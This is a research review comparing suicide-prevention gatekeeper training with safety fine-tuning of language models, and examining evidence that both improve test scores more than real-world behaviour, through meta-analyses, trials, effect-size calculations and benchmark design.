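# When safety training improves test answers but not deployed behaviour: evidence from suicide-prevention gatekeepers and language models

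## What gatekeeper training and safety fine-tuning are, and what counts as a gap

Gatekeeper training is a form of suicide prevention that teaches people such as teachers, colleagues, chaplains and friends to notice that someone may be suicidal, ask about it, and direct the person to help. Safety fine-tuning is a stage of training that follows the initial training of a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use it to make the model's replies and actions safe. People in distress now turn to chatbots as well as to friends and teachers, so a trained person and a trained model can face the same task of responding well to someone who discloses thoughts of suicide.

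Researchers can easily find out how a trainee or a model answers a test, but it is much harder to observe what either does with a person in crisis. Taken together, studies of gatekeepers show that knowledge and confidence rise far more after training than intervention behaviour (what trainees do with a person at risk). Similarly, safety fine-tuning may raise language models' scores on written test cases more than it improves their long conversations with real users.

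### Gatekeeper training

Burnette, Ramchand and Ayer (2015) reviewed the field for the US research organisation RAND in *Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*. They use the US government's definition of a gatekeeper as someone whose ordinary routine brings them face to face with many people in a community. In the US Army and Marine Corps, these are typically noncommissioned officers and chaplains. Schools train teachers and other staff, and sometimes students, while medical settings train emergency and primary care staff. Hawgood, Woodward and colleagues (2021), in *Gatekeeper Training and Minimum Standards of Competency*, distinguish community gatekeepers, such as clergy and co-workers, from professionals who meet people at risk through their work. Community gatekeepers have the narrower role of identifying people at risk and referring them, leaving assessment and treatment to clinicians.

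Courses last from about an hour to two days. A widely used short one is QPR, which stands for Question, Persuade, Refer. NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, a review by the US National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices, describes a session of one to two hours. An instructor covers statistics, common myths and warning signs, then teaches the three steps in the name. Trainees watch a short video and take home a booklet and a wallet card with prompts. SPRC's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, a US support body, lists role-play as something to include where time permits, so some trainees may finish without having practised asking anyone about suicide. Longer courses cover more. The two-day Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, for example, includes safety planning, in which the gatekeeper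 and the person at risk agree on how to get through a crisis.

Such a course can prevent a suicide only through a chain of steps, which Burnette and colleagues set out as a model. Training changes the trainee's knowledge about suicide, beliefs about whether it is preventable, reluctance to intervene, and self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to help. These changes make the trainee more likely to intervene by asking, supporting and referring, which should then reduce attempts and deaths. *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention* (Spafford, 2023) adds a step based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how attitudes become actions. Knowledge, attitudes and confidence first raise the intention to intervene, which then leads to behaviour.

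The evidence is weaker for later steps in the chain. Burnette and colleagues gathered 53 studies, only eight of them experiments. They found substantial evidence that training raises knowledge, but no study of whether knowledge changes intervention behaviour. Nine years later, *What is known about suicide prevention gatekeeper training* (2024) reported that little was still known about whether courses change what trainees do. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* rejects the suicide rate as the key indicator of a programme's success because suicides are so rare and rates so hard to establish.

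Researchers therefore measure the links they can. The studies in NREPP's entry used a 14-item knowledge test with right and wrong answers, and scales on which trainees rated their own knowledge and confidence. One study also filmed each trainee for five to ten minutes with an actor who played a distressed young person. A rater then scored skills such as listening, asking directly about suicide and making a referral, each from 0 to 3. The "gatekeeper behavior" scale in *Brief gatekeeper training for suicide prevention in an ethnic minority population* measures intention, the link before behaviour, through questions about how likely the trainee would be to ask, encourage treatment or pass on a phone number.

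Because these scales differ, researchers compare them by effect size, which is a change, or a difference between groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and training adds 6, the effect size is 0.4. NREPP's entry reports a trial in 32 schools where, a year after the course, trained staff scored 0.41 standard deviations above untrained staff on the knowledge test and 1.32 above them on self-rated knowledge, a difference about three times as large.

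### Safety fine-tuning

A language model is first trained to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has had only this initial training. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with state governors, an executive order and facts about the calendar. This initial training does not prepare a model to answer a question, let alone respond to someone who mentions suicide. Developers build that behaviour afterwards, usually by combining several methods.

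The simplest method of safety fine-tuning is to show the model example replies and adjust it until it produces similar ones, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. This work can draw on examples from experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes clinicians writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts and rating the responses of different models.

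People often find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the steps. Human annotators rank pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the ranked pairs. It has become a standard choice for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

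Written principles can replace some of the human labour. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own replies against a list of principles, and developers train it on the results. Anthropic now has its model Claude use a long document of this kind, *Claude's constitution*, to produce example conversations, replies and rankings for training later versions. The document warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals. For conversations about suicide, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning on human preferences and data it generates from its view of Claude's character.

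Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show exactly what one such reward contains. Working at OpenAI on the training of GPT-5, they scored each reply for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A reply that gives dangerous detail and fully satisfies the request might have *h* = 0.9, but its *s* is 0, so its reward is also 0. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A reply that withholds the detail, explains why and points to real help might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.7, for a reward of 0.7. Training pushes the model towards this third kind of reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for suicide and self-harm that builds on the same approach.

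Both scores in this formula depend only on the prompt and the final reply, so a reply can earn full marks without anyone knowing what the user did next. Like the gatekeeper's knowledge test, the reward measures whether the answer is right, which is the first link in the chain.

### The model and the deployed system

Developers and outside researchers check the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several hundred messages that mention suicide and a list of what a good reply must contain. Many benchmarks are single-turn, with one message and one reply. Multi-turn tests run over several exchanges, often with another language model playing the user.

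Most benchmarks test the model alone, but users usually reach it through a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Claude.ai likewise gives its model standing instructions before every conversation and uses a classifier, a small separate model, to scan the conversation for signs of risk. When the classifier detects them, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. ChatGPT can also use what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations.

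A benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate how safe a model is for its users. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without Claude's standing instructions to see the model's underlying tendencies. A Claude.ai user may see a helpline banner even when the reply mentions no helpline. The same user may also have been writing for hours, which a one-message test doesn't cover. Anyone can run an open-weight model with none of the surrounding safeguards.

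### The two chains side by side

| Step | Gatekeepers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Test answer | Knowledge questions, ratings of one's own confidence and intention | A reply to one written message, scored by a rule |
| Simulated conversation | Role-play with an actor | Several exchanges with a scripted or simulated user |
| Real conversation | Asking, supporting and referring a person at risk | The deployed system's replies to actual users |
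| Effect on the person | Reaching help, fewer attempts and deaths | Reaching help, fewer attempts and deaths |

Some tests don't fit neatly into one row. In a replay test, Anthropic has a newer model continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback. The user's messages are real, but the user never reads the new reply.

The parallel is imperfect. Models have no real counterpart to the confidence scales on which gatekeepers show some of their largest gains. Gatekeepers may also have few opportunities to intervene. A teacher may go a year after the course without meeting a suicidal pupil, so a low count of interventions may reflect a lack of opportunity. A chatbot has an opportunity whenever a user's message signals risk, so studies of models can report the share of conversations that went well, whereas studies of gatekeepers often have only a count of interventions per trainee.

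### Gap in level and gap in gain

"Better on the test than in practice" can mean two things. Write *T* for the share of test answers that are right and *B* for the share of conversations handled well, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The gap in level is the difference at one moment:

gap in level after training = *T*₁ − *B*₁.

The gap in gain compares improvements:

gap in gain = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀).

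The gap in gain equals the gap in level after training minus the gap in level before it, so it measures how much training has widened the gap between test and practice.

A model can have a large gap in level and no gap in gain. In a hypothetical example, training raises a model's score from 98% to 99% on single messages and from 40% to 70% in long conversations. Training has halved the gap in level, from 58 points to 29, but a researcher who tested only the finished model might see the remaining gap and conclude that training had taught it to pass tests. The single-message score had almost no room to improve. Scores on real benchmarks also come close to 100%. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of Anthropic's single messages involving clear risk, so no later model could gain more than 2.8 points there.

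Another weakness of levels is that they depend on how hard the test's author made the cases. OpenAI chooses cases likely to draw bad replies for its mental-health evaluations, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Even with the same model, a gap in level would widen with harder conversations and close with easier ones. Gains depend less on case difficulty, provided the researcher uses the same cases before and after training.

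### Three ways to compare gains

Even when all four numbers are known, the answer can depend on the scale. The percentage-point change is the later share minus the earlier one. The relative fall in failures is the drop in the failure rate as a proportion of the earlier rate, so going from 10% to 5% is a fall of half. The change in log-odds is the change in ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, where *p* is the share of successes. The table applies each measure to four invented cases, with the gain on the test first and the gain in conversations second.

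| Test; conversations | Percentage points | Fall in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98→99%; 40→70% | 1; 30 | 50%; 50% | 0.70; 1.25 |
| 97→99%; 60→70% | 2; 10 | 67%; 25% | 1.12; 0.44 |
| 80→90%; 5→15% | 10; 10 | 50%; 11% | 0.81; 1.21 |
| 50→80%; 20→22% | 30; 2 | 60%; 2.5% | 1.39; 0.12 |

In the top row, the test does not gain more than conversations on any measure. In the bottom row, it gains far more on all of them, so there is clearly a gap in gain. In the middle rows, the answer depends on the measure. When the test is near its ceiling, as in 97→99%, conversations gain more in points, but the test gains more on the other two measures. When conversations are near the floor, as in 5→15%, one measure shows a tie, one a larger gain for the test, and one a larger gain for conversations. This happens because log-odds behave like the fall in failures when success is common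 and like the relative rise in successes when success is rare.

Percentage points give the number of extra conversations in a hundred that go well. Log-odds suit comparisons between tasks of unequal difficulty, and dividing a change in log-odds by about 1.8 gives a rough effect size that can be compared with those in the gatekeeper studies. When scores are close to 100%, both log-odds and reductions in failures depend on very few cases. On a test of 200 messages, for example, going from 98% to 99% means two fewer mistakes.

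Published figures often mix the scales. OpenAI reported that an update in October 2025 raised compliance with its guidelines from 77% to 91% on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, and cut non-compliant replies in real traffic by an estimated 65%. The 14-point gain on the test means that failures fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction, which is close to the estimated reduction in traffic. The traffic figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. OpenAI gave no failure rates for the traffic, so the two improvements can't be compared in percentage points. It later stated that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", which is even harder to interpret because it could describe a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

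The gatekeeper finding is a gap in gain, meaning that training improves knowledge and confidence much more than behaviour. To look for the same gap in a language model, a researcher needs test answers and conversations from before and after the same safety training. Most studies of models test them only once, after training is finished. These studies can show a gap in level, where a model does better on tests than in conversations, but not whether safety fine-tuning widened the gap, narrowed it or didn't change it.

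## Questionnaire studies of gatekeepers before and after training

Most evidence on gatekeeper training comes from questionnaires that trainees fill in before a course, straight after it and sometimes again a few months later. Comparing the scores can show whether trainees' test answers improved more than their behaviour. The main weakness of these studies is that trainees report their own behaviour.

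### Intention and behaviour in 43 studies

The fullest summary is Spafford's 2023 meta-analysis, which covers 43 studies that measured adults' intention to intervene, their intervention behaviour, or both, before and after a course. In the 2024 journal version, Spafford and colleagues report a total of 21,720 participants. The courses lasted 2.9 hours on average. About half of the studies concerned QPR, and most took place in schools or universities. Researchers measured intention in 33 studies but behaviour in only 17, and just nine of those 17 gave behaviour figures that Spafford could pool.

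| Outcome | Time since the course | Studies | Average gain in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | None | 24 | 1.03 (0.80 to 1.25) |
| Intention | Up to six months | 11 | 0.78 (0.59 to 0.97) |
| Behaviour | Up to six months | 9 | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.46) |
| Behaviour | More than six months | 2 | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.03 moves the average trainee from the middle of the group to about the 85th percentile of its scores before training, and a gain of 0.33 to about the 63rd. The effect on behaviour is small, but its interval is well above zero, and all the individual estimates behind the average are positive, from 0.12 to 0.84. These figures therefore do not support the conclusion that gatekeeper training changes what people intend but not what they do.

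Comparing 1.03 with 0.33 also overstates the gap, because intention was measured on the day of the course and behaviour months later. Trainees have no chance to use their new skills on the day itself. At up to six months, the gains are 0.78 for intention and 0.33 for behaviour, so intention rose a little over twice as much. These two averages still come from partly different studies. Lancaster and colleagues measured both outcomes in people who took an online course. At follow-up, the trainees' intention had risen by 0.75 and their behaviour by 0.20, with an interval for behaviour that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.41).

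*Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* includes two studies of American students in which training improved knowledge much more than behaviour. Students who took QPR gained 1.46 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.12 on referring others to campus mental health services. Students on another short course gained 1.62 on knowledge, 0.12 on identifying any suicidal student and 0.24 on making at least one referral. The review's behaviour category also includes trainees' confidence and comfort, with effects as large as 2.94, so averaging the whole category would hide the gap between knowledge and these actions.

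Spafford's figures describe change over time but cannot establish that the courses caused it, because 32 of the 43 studies had no comparison group and only three randomised their participants. A local suicide or a public campaign could also lead people to ask about suicide more often. Separating such influences from the effect of the course requires a comparison group, as in *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which randomised 84 Chinese schools.

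The pooled data also do not show whether longer courses improve behaviour more. In the one study of an advanced course with a short follow-up, behaviour rose by 0.86, compared with an average of 0.30 for basic courses. At follow-ups beyond six months, it rose by 0.20 for the only advanced course and 0.30 for the only basic one.

### Trainees followed for six months

*Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* (Plöderl, Fartacek and colleagues, 2023) measured test answers, confidence and behaviour in the same people. It evaluated 28 courses from the programme, called SUPRA, with 427 participants between April and November 2019. The courses were planned to last about eight hours each and used slides, role-play and case discussion. Many participants were nurses, psychologists or social workers, and about a quarter came from mental-health professions.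 They answered questionnaires on paper just before and just after the course, and online six months later. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the six-month figures.

| Outcome | Straight after | At six months |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, ten questions | 0.83 | 0.60 (0.36 to 0.83) |
| Rating of one's own knowledge | 1.09 | 1.06 (0.84 to 1.29) |
| Feeling prepared for the role | 0.89 | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.13) |
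| Confidence in performing the role | 0.83 | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.92) |
| Lower reluctance to engage | 0.51 | 0.29 (0.06 to 0.53) |
| Use of gatekeeper behaviours with suicidal people | – | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Asking about suicide after warning signs | – | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.33) |
| Asking depressed people about suicide | – | 0.13 (−0.07 to 0.32) |
| Number of suicidal people personally referred | – | 0.12 (−0.11 to 0.35) |

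At six months, knowledge had risen two and a half to five times as much as the behaviour measures, and self-rated knowledge and preparedness had risen even more. Only the first two behaviour measures rose significantly. The share of trainees reporting an appropriate referral rose from 56% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Austrian courses were not unusually weak. Plöderl and colleagues calculated average effects from earlier evaluations with follow-ups of three to six months: 0.62 for knowledge, 0.13 for asking about suicide, 0.23 for personal referrals and 0.40 for the use of gatekeeper behaviours.

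The six-month results come from few people, though. Only 135 of the 427 participants answered any of the last questionnaire. The researchers linked answers anonymously using codes that trainees had made up, and could clearly match the first and last questionnaires for just 91 people, about a fifth of those who started.

The behaviour result was weaker still in Quebec, where trainers have run a provincial programme since 2008. In *Evaluation of the outcomes of the Quebec provincial suicide prevention gatekeeper training*, Montiel and Mishara (2024) enrolled 159 people who had signed up for a seven-hour course, 78 of whom completed all three questionnaires. Average scores on a 12-question knowledge test rose from 8.4 before the course to 10.5 a week after it, then fell to 10.1 at six months. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 27, rose from 16.7 to 23.0, then fell to 21.3. The gains that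 remained at six months had effect sizes of 0.95 for knowledge and 1.01 for confidence.

Montiel and Mishara measured helping by asking trainees how many people in distress or at risk they had identified, or been approached by, in the previous six months. The average among the 78 trainees went from 0.41 before the course to 0.46 after it, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations that was far from statistically significant. More than half of the trainees had helped nobody in either period.

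The gap in Quebec also appears in the raw numbers. Wrong answers on the knowledge test fell by nearly half between the first questionnaire and the last, while the number of people helped rose by an eighth, from 32 to 36. That rise came entirely from people who approached the trainees for help. The number whom trainees identified themselves went from 17 to 16, although the course teaches them to spot people at risk.

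The Quebec study was too small to rule out a modest rise in helping. With 78 people, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, about the size of Spafford's pooled effect, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

A later study was much larger, but its design provides little evidence about changes in behaviour. In *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues (2026) studied 9,182 people who took a free one-hour Dutch course on suicide among young people. Straight after the course, professionals' ratings of their own knowledge had risen by 1.98 standard deviations, and those of relatives, friends and other private participants by 2.12. Among the 913 people who answered again three months later, the gains were still 1.30 and 1.42.

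Of these 913, about 40% had talked with a young person about suicide since the course and 27% had helped one to find support. The researchers had not asked about either before the course, so nobody can tell whether these shares rose. Neither the trainees' knowledge nor their confidence, as they rated them straight after the course, predicted who would talk to a young person about suicide or help one find support. People who had taken further suicide-prevention training were more likely to do both, perhaps because that training helped or because more committed people sought it out.

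Knowledge and confidence at three months correlated weakly with having helped someone (0.14 to 0.18). Confident people may help more, or helping someone may make people more confident. The direction is also unclear in the Quebec data. Each extra point on the intention scale went with roughly triple the odds of having helped someone, but trainees reported both on the same questionnaire, six months after the course. Knowledge and confidence did not predict helping in the Quebec data.

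### How quickly the gains fade

A wide gap between test answers and behaviour straight after a course could close within months, without any change in behaviour, if knowledge and confidence soon faded. *The Long-Term Efficacy of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training* (Holmes, Clacy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that questioned trainees before a course, after it and again later. Gains in knowledge and confidence lasted best. According to Spafford's summary of the review's counts, confidence rose in all 16 studies that measured it and mostly stayed above its starting level at follow-up. In 11 of 18 studies of knowledge, it declined somewhat but stayed above its starting level. In four of the seven studies that followed attitudes, they had returned to their original level after a few months.

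Holmes and colleagues concluded that training translates poorly into intervention behaviour, though the evidence was somewhat better for referrals than for identifying people at risk or intervening with them. *Preventing adolescent suicide* (2019), a review of programmes for teachers and parents, likewise reports better suicide literacy but little evidence that behaviour changed.

Holmes and colleagues also judged the effect on intention to be weak, whereas Spafford's average for intention at up to six months is large. Spafford's estimate deserves more weight because it pooled effect sizes and included several more years of studies. If Spafford is right, most of training's effect is lost between intending to help and helping. If Holmes and colleagues are right, much of it is lost earlier, and many trainees leave a course informed and confident but without a firm intention to act.

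### Flaws that would hide part of the gap

All of these studies have defects, but the defects do not all distort the comparison in the same direction. Poor knowledge tests, for example, make the gap look smaller than it is, because random error in a test widens the spread of scores and so shrinks the effect size. Under the standard model of measurement error, the observed effect equals the true effect multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

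Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, was only 0.27 for the Austrian knowledge test. If that figure is taken at face value, correcting for unreliability would raise the six-month knowledge gain from 0.60 to about 1.15. The scale for the use of gatekeeper behaviours had an alpha of 0.87, so the same correction would raise its gain only from 0.24 to 0.26.

That correction is probably too large. Alpha measures how much people who get one question right also tend to get the others right, and there is little reason to expect someone who knows which groups have high suicide rates to also know how to handle a crisis. Montiel and Mishara explain the low alpha of their own test (0.36 to 0.52) this way. Even so, noise in the knowledge tests cannot have created the gap, because it lowers the knowledge gain.

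The low reliability makes it harder to say what trainees learned. In Austria, the share who correctly answered a question about the social groups most at risk rose from 40% to 89%. On a question about warning signs, which are central to a gatekeeper's role, the share fell from 76% to 70% straight after the course and was 80% at six months. On a question about connecting with suicidal people, 93% were right before the course, which left almost no room to improve. Ceilings like this also hide part of the knowledge gain.

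Self-reported behaviour is a more serious problem. All 43 studies in Spafford's meta-analysis relied on self-report, mostly through unvalidated questionnaires that the researchers had written themselves. After a course, trainees know they are supposed to ask about suicide, and some will remember or describe their conduct more favourably. They may also count conversations they would not have thought worth mentioning before. Both would inflate the reported gain in behaviour.

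Trainees can overstate their behaviour in a self-report much more easily than they can inflate their score on a knowledge test with right and wrong answers, so comparing the two probably makes the gap look too small. Trainees can also overstate their own knowledge and confidence, so when these are self-rated, the bias could go either way. The Austrian and Quebec knowledge tests are therefore better evidence of a gap than the very large gains in self-rated knowledge among the Dutch trainees.

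Drop-out probably biases the results in the same direction as self-report. Spafford points out that people who have used their skills may be more willing to answer a follow-up questionnaire than those who have not. More than half of the 43 studies lost over a fifth of their participants by the last measurement. In the Dutch study, 88% of those who had answered straight after the course did not answer three months later.

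In the Austrian study, the four behaviour measures rose by between 0.31 and 0.40 standard deviations on the published averages, which appear to include everyone who answered at each point. Among the 91 people whose answers the researchers could match, the same measures rose by only 0.12 to 0.24, probably because those who answered at six months had been somewhat more active from the start. Studies that compare unmatched groups may therefore report gains in behaviour that are partly due to a change in who replied.

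Matching does not remove the problem entirely, since the 91 may still differ from the rest in how they changed. Plöderl and colleagues found only small differences between the matched trainees and the others before and straight after the course. The one significant exception was that the unmatched trainees had become less reluctant to engage with suicidal people, so the follow-up may understate how much that attitude improved.

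### Flaws that would exaggerate it

The most important flaw on the other side is that trainees may have few opportunities to intervene, and a course can add to those opportunities only by helping trainees notice people they would have missed.

A hypothetical example shows how much this lowers the effect size. Suppose trainees meet, on average, one person at risk every two periods of six months, and a course raises the chance that they act from 40% to 60%. Interventions per trainee then go from 0.2 to 0.3 in six months. If the meetings occur at random, the effect size is approximately

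*d* = √*m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / √((*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2),

where *m* is the average number of people at risk whom a trainee meets in the period, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of acting before and after the course. With *m* = 0.5 this gives 0.2, although the trainees now intervene half as often again. School counsellors who met ten times as many people at risk and changed in exactly the same way would have an effect size of 0.63.

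The effects of 0.12 to 0.33 in the questionnaire studies could therefore reflect a substantial improvement in how trainees treat the few people at risk they meet. Trainees can answer knowledge questions without meeting anyone at risk, so a lack of opportunities does not reduce the measured knowledge gain. Comparing the two effect sizes directly makes the gap between knowledge and behaviour look wider than it would if researchers could measure what trainees do at each opportunity.

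Quebec's flat result does not rule out this explanation. Helping rose there by an eighth, compared with a half in the example, but with only 32 people helped before the course and 36 after it, chance could hide a rise of a half. Most of the pooled evidence on behaviour also comes from the first six months, and only two of Spafford's studies gave usable figures for a longer period. Their average gain was 0.22, which does not show behaviour catching up over time, but two studies are too few to be sure.

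The pandemic probably reduced opportunities further. Austria's first lockdown fell within the six-month follow-up, and trainees who replied before it showed somewhat larger gains in behaviour, though the difference was not significant. Montiel and Mishara recruited trainees between March 2020 and December 2021, when many people in Quebec worked from home.

People's reasons for signing up can also make the gain look smaller. Someone may take a course because a friend or pupil is already in trouble, as von Spreckelsen and colleagues suggest for relatives and friends. That person would then help more than usual in the months before the course, and might help less afterwards even if the course worked. The Quebec figures fit this pattern. The 23 trainees who had helped someone before the course helped 32 people before it and 25 after, while the other 55 went from none to 11. Chance variation would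 produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show why these people enrolled.

Volunteers may also have little room to improve. Trainees in Quebec scored 4.7 out of 6 on intention before the course, and Montiel and Mishara suggest that many were already motivated to help. This would limit the gain in both intention and behaviour, and may be why intention rose by only 0.39 in Quebec, compared with Spafford's average of 1.03.

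Better questions could remove much of the uncertainty about whether gatekeepers had an opportunity to intervene. The Dutch questionnaire had separate answers for people who had seen a young person with suicidal thoughts but had not talked to them, and for people who had not seen one. But the researchers merged the two answers into a single "no" in their analysis. The 40% who had a conversation are therefore a share of everyone who replied, including people who never had the opportunity.

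Montiel and Mishara did ask what happened to each person a trainee had helped. Trainees referred 75% of these people before the course and 88% after it. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and they exclude anyone whose distress a trainee failed to notice. But they come closer to measuring the share of conversations handled well than a count per trainee does. The course may have improved the help trainees gave without increasing the number of people they helped.

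## Gatekeepers observed: trials, role-plays, monitored calls and population records

Few studies of gatekeepers have both a control group and a measure of behaviour other than trainees' own accounts. Most randomised trials rely on those accounts, while studies of deaths and attempts compare places that chose to run the training with places that chose not to.

### Which school staff began to ask

The best-known randomised trial of QPR took place in 32 middle and high schools in Cobb County, Georgia, with 55,000 students. *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?* (Wyman, Brown and colleagues, 2006) presented early results, and the full results were published in 2008. The researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to receive a 90-minute course from January 2004, while the other half waited. They surveyed a random sample of 342 staff, 60% of them teachers,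 before the course and about a year later.

Trained staff ended up 0.46 standard deviations ahead of the waiting group on knowledge and 1.22 ahead on confidence in the role. They were 0.23 ahead on both measures of behaviour, which were the number of students they had asked about suicide in the past six months and a scale covering steps such as making an immediate referral. NREPP's entry gives similar final results for knowledge and the same results for confidence. It has no figure for behaviour because none of the five outcomes the registry reviewed for QPR measured what trainees did with a real person at risk.

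The order in which schools went was random, so outside events are unlikely to explain these differences. The behaviour effect is still about as small as in the uncontrolled questionnaire studies, which suggests that the lack of control groups in those studies did not create the gap. But randomisation does not solve the problem of self-report.

The effect was also uneven. Wyman and colleagues estimated that the training did not increase how often 87% of staff asked students about suicide. More than three quarters never asked a student during the study. The increase came mostly from staff who already asked students about suicide or distress before the course. If the 87% gained nothing, an average gain of 0.23 standard deviations would imply a gain of about 1.8 standard deviations among the remaining 13%.

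Confidence, by contrast, rose most among the staff who had felt least prepared, so those with the largest gains on the questionnaire were often not the ones who changed what they did.

Results also differed by job. Teachers gained knowledge and confidence, but they asked students about suicide more often only if they already talked to them about such matters. Support staff improved their attitudes without changing their behaviour. Administrators asked about suicide more often, and the course raised awareness among counsellors and health staff, which the researchers had not expected. These last two groups had only about 34 and 27 people across both halves of the trial, so their results are tentative.

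Wyman and colleagues used the trial to compare two accounts of how gatekeeper training works. In what they call the surveillance account, suicidal students show warning signs and adults who know the signs will notice more of them, so the benefit should grow in proportion to the number of staff trained. In the engagement account, many students hide their distress, and adults find out only if those students already talk to them.

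A survey of students supported the engagement account. Only 18% of those who had attempted suicide said they would talk to a counsellor if overwhelmed, compared with 38% of other students. The staff data also supported it. Having a close relationship with students and asking them about distress predicted which staff referred students a year later, but the course changed neither. Changes in knowledge and attitudes did not predict referral.

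Opportunity may explain part of this pattern, since staff who already talk to students about distress probably meet more students at risk.

Robinson-Link, Hoover and colleagues (2019), in *Is Gatekeeper Training Enough for Suicide Prevention?*, tried to account for how many opportunities each teacher had to intervene. They asked 781 Maryland teachers how many students had worried them in the past two months, how many of those they had spoken to and how many they had referred. Dividing each of the last two numbers by the first gives the share of recognised cases in which the teacher acted. The teachers had taken an hour-long online course, Kognito, in which they practised approaching three virtual students and received feedback. Their confidence and stated likelihood of intervening rose, but the shares had not risen three months later.

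This study had no control group and relied on self-report, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Georgia trial. It still weakens the argument that behaviour appears unchanged only because opportunities to act are rare. But if the course led teachers to notice milder cases, which need a conversation or a referral less often, the shares could stay level even though teachers were handling serious cases better.

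In Maryland, teachers who had approached students before the course went on to make fewer referrals, the opposite of what Robinson-Link and colleagues had expected from the Georgia results. Regression to the mean could account for this, since people selected because they were active in one two-month period will tend to be less active in the next. In Georgia, the same effect would have applied to both groups in the trial, so it cannot explain why trained staff did better.

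### Other trials with a comparison group

In *Randomized trial of suicide gatekeeper training for social work students*, 70 advanced master's students were randomly assigned to take QPR or not. Knowledge, confidence and skills improved more in the trained group, but referrals and other gatekeeper behaviours rose in both groups, perhaps because the students were gaining experience with clients anyway. Without a control group, the trial might have seemed to show that QPR improved behaviour.

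Some trials have found a change in what trainees did. In *Mental health first aid training in a workplace setting*, Kitchener and Jorm (2004) randomised 301 employees of two Australian government departments to take a Mental Health First Aid course immediately or wait five months. The course covers mental-health problems in general, including suicide. Trained employees became more likely to advise people to seek professional help.

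Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder (2022), in *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program Encompassing Both Student and Teacher Training*, found that trained staff in German secondary schools had more conversations with students in need. They assigned 12 schools in turn to train staff, train students, train both or wait. Each group had only about three schools, so one unusually active school could have affected the result.

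Lipson and colleagues (2014), in *Gatekeeper Training and Access to Mental Health Care at Universities and Colleges*, examined whether training led people to get help, which none of the results above shows. Between 2009 and 2011 they paired residence halls on 32 American campuses and randomly chose one hall from each pair. In the chosen halls, the resident advisers, who are students living in a hall and looking after its other residents, took Mental Health First Aid in addition to their usual training. The researchers surveyed 2,543 advisers and residents, and obtained records from campus mental-health centres showing how many people from each hall had used the centres.

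The advisers' self-rated knowledge rose by 0.38 standard deviations, their self-rated ability to spot students in distress by 0.19, and their confidence to help by 0.17. The course had no apparent effect on how much the students around them used mental-health care.

Faulty memory is unlikely to explain this result, because it comes from records, but the records measure an outcome several steps removed from the training. For the training to affect them, an adviser has to notice a student's distress and raise it, the student has to agree to seek help, and the centre has to have an appointment. An adviser might also have handled a conversation well without sending the student to the centre. Advisers in the control halls had received their usual training too, which made a difference between the groups harder to find. The course only modestly increased what advisers believed they could do, so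 it had little chance of changing an outcome that depends on so many other people.

### A trial in First Nations communities

Sareen, Isaak and colleagues (2013), in *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention in first nations community members*, tested the two-day Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) on reserves in north-western Manitoba. They randomly assigned 31 people to ASIST and 24 to a two-day resilience retreat that did not teach suicide intervention. Both groups answered questionnaires beforehand, immediately afterwards and six months later. The main outcome was the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a validated scale of a person's capacity to respond to suicidal behaviour.

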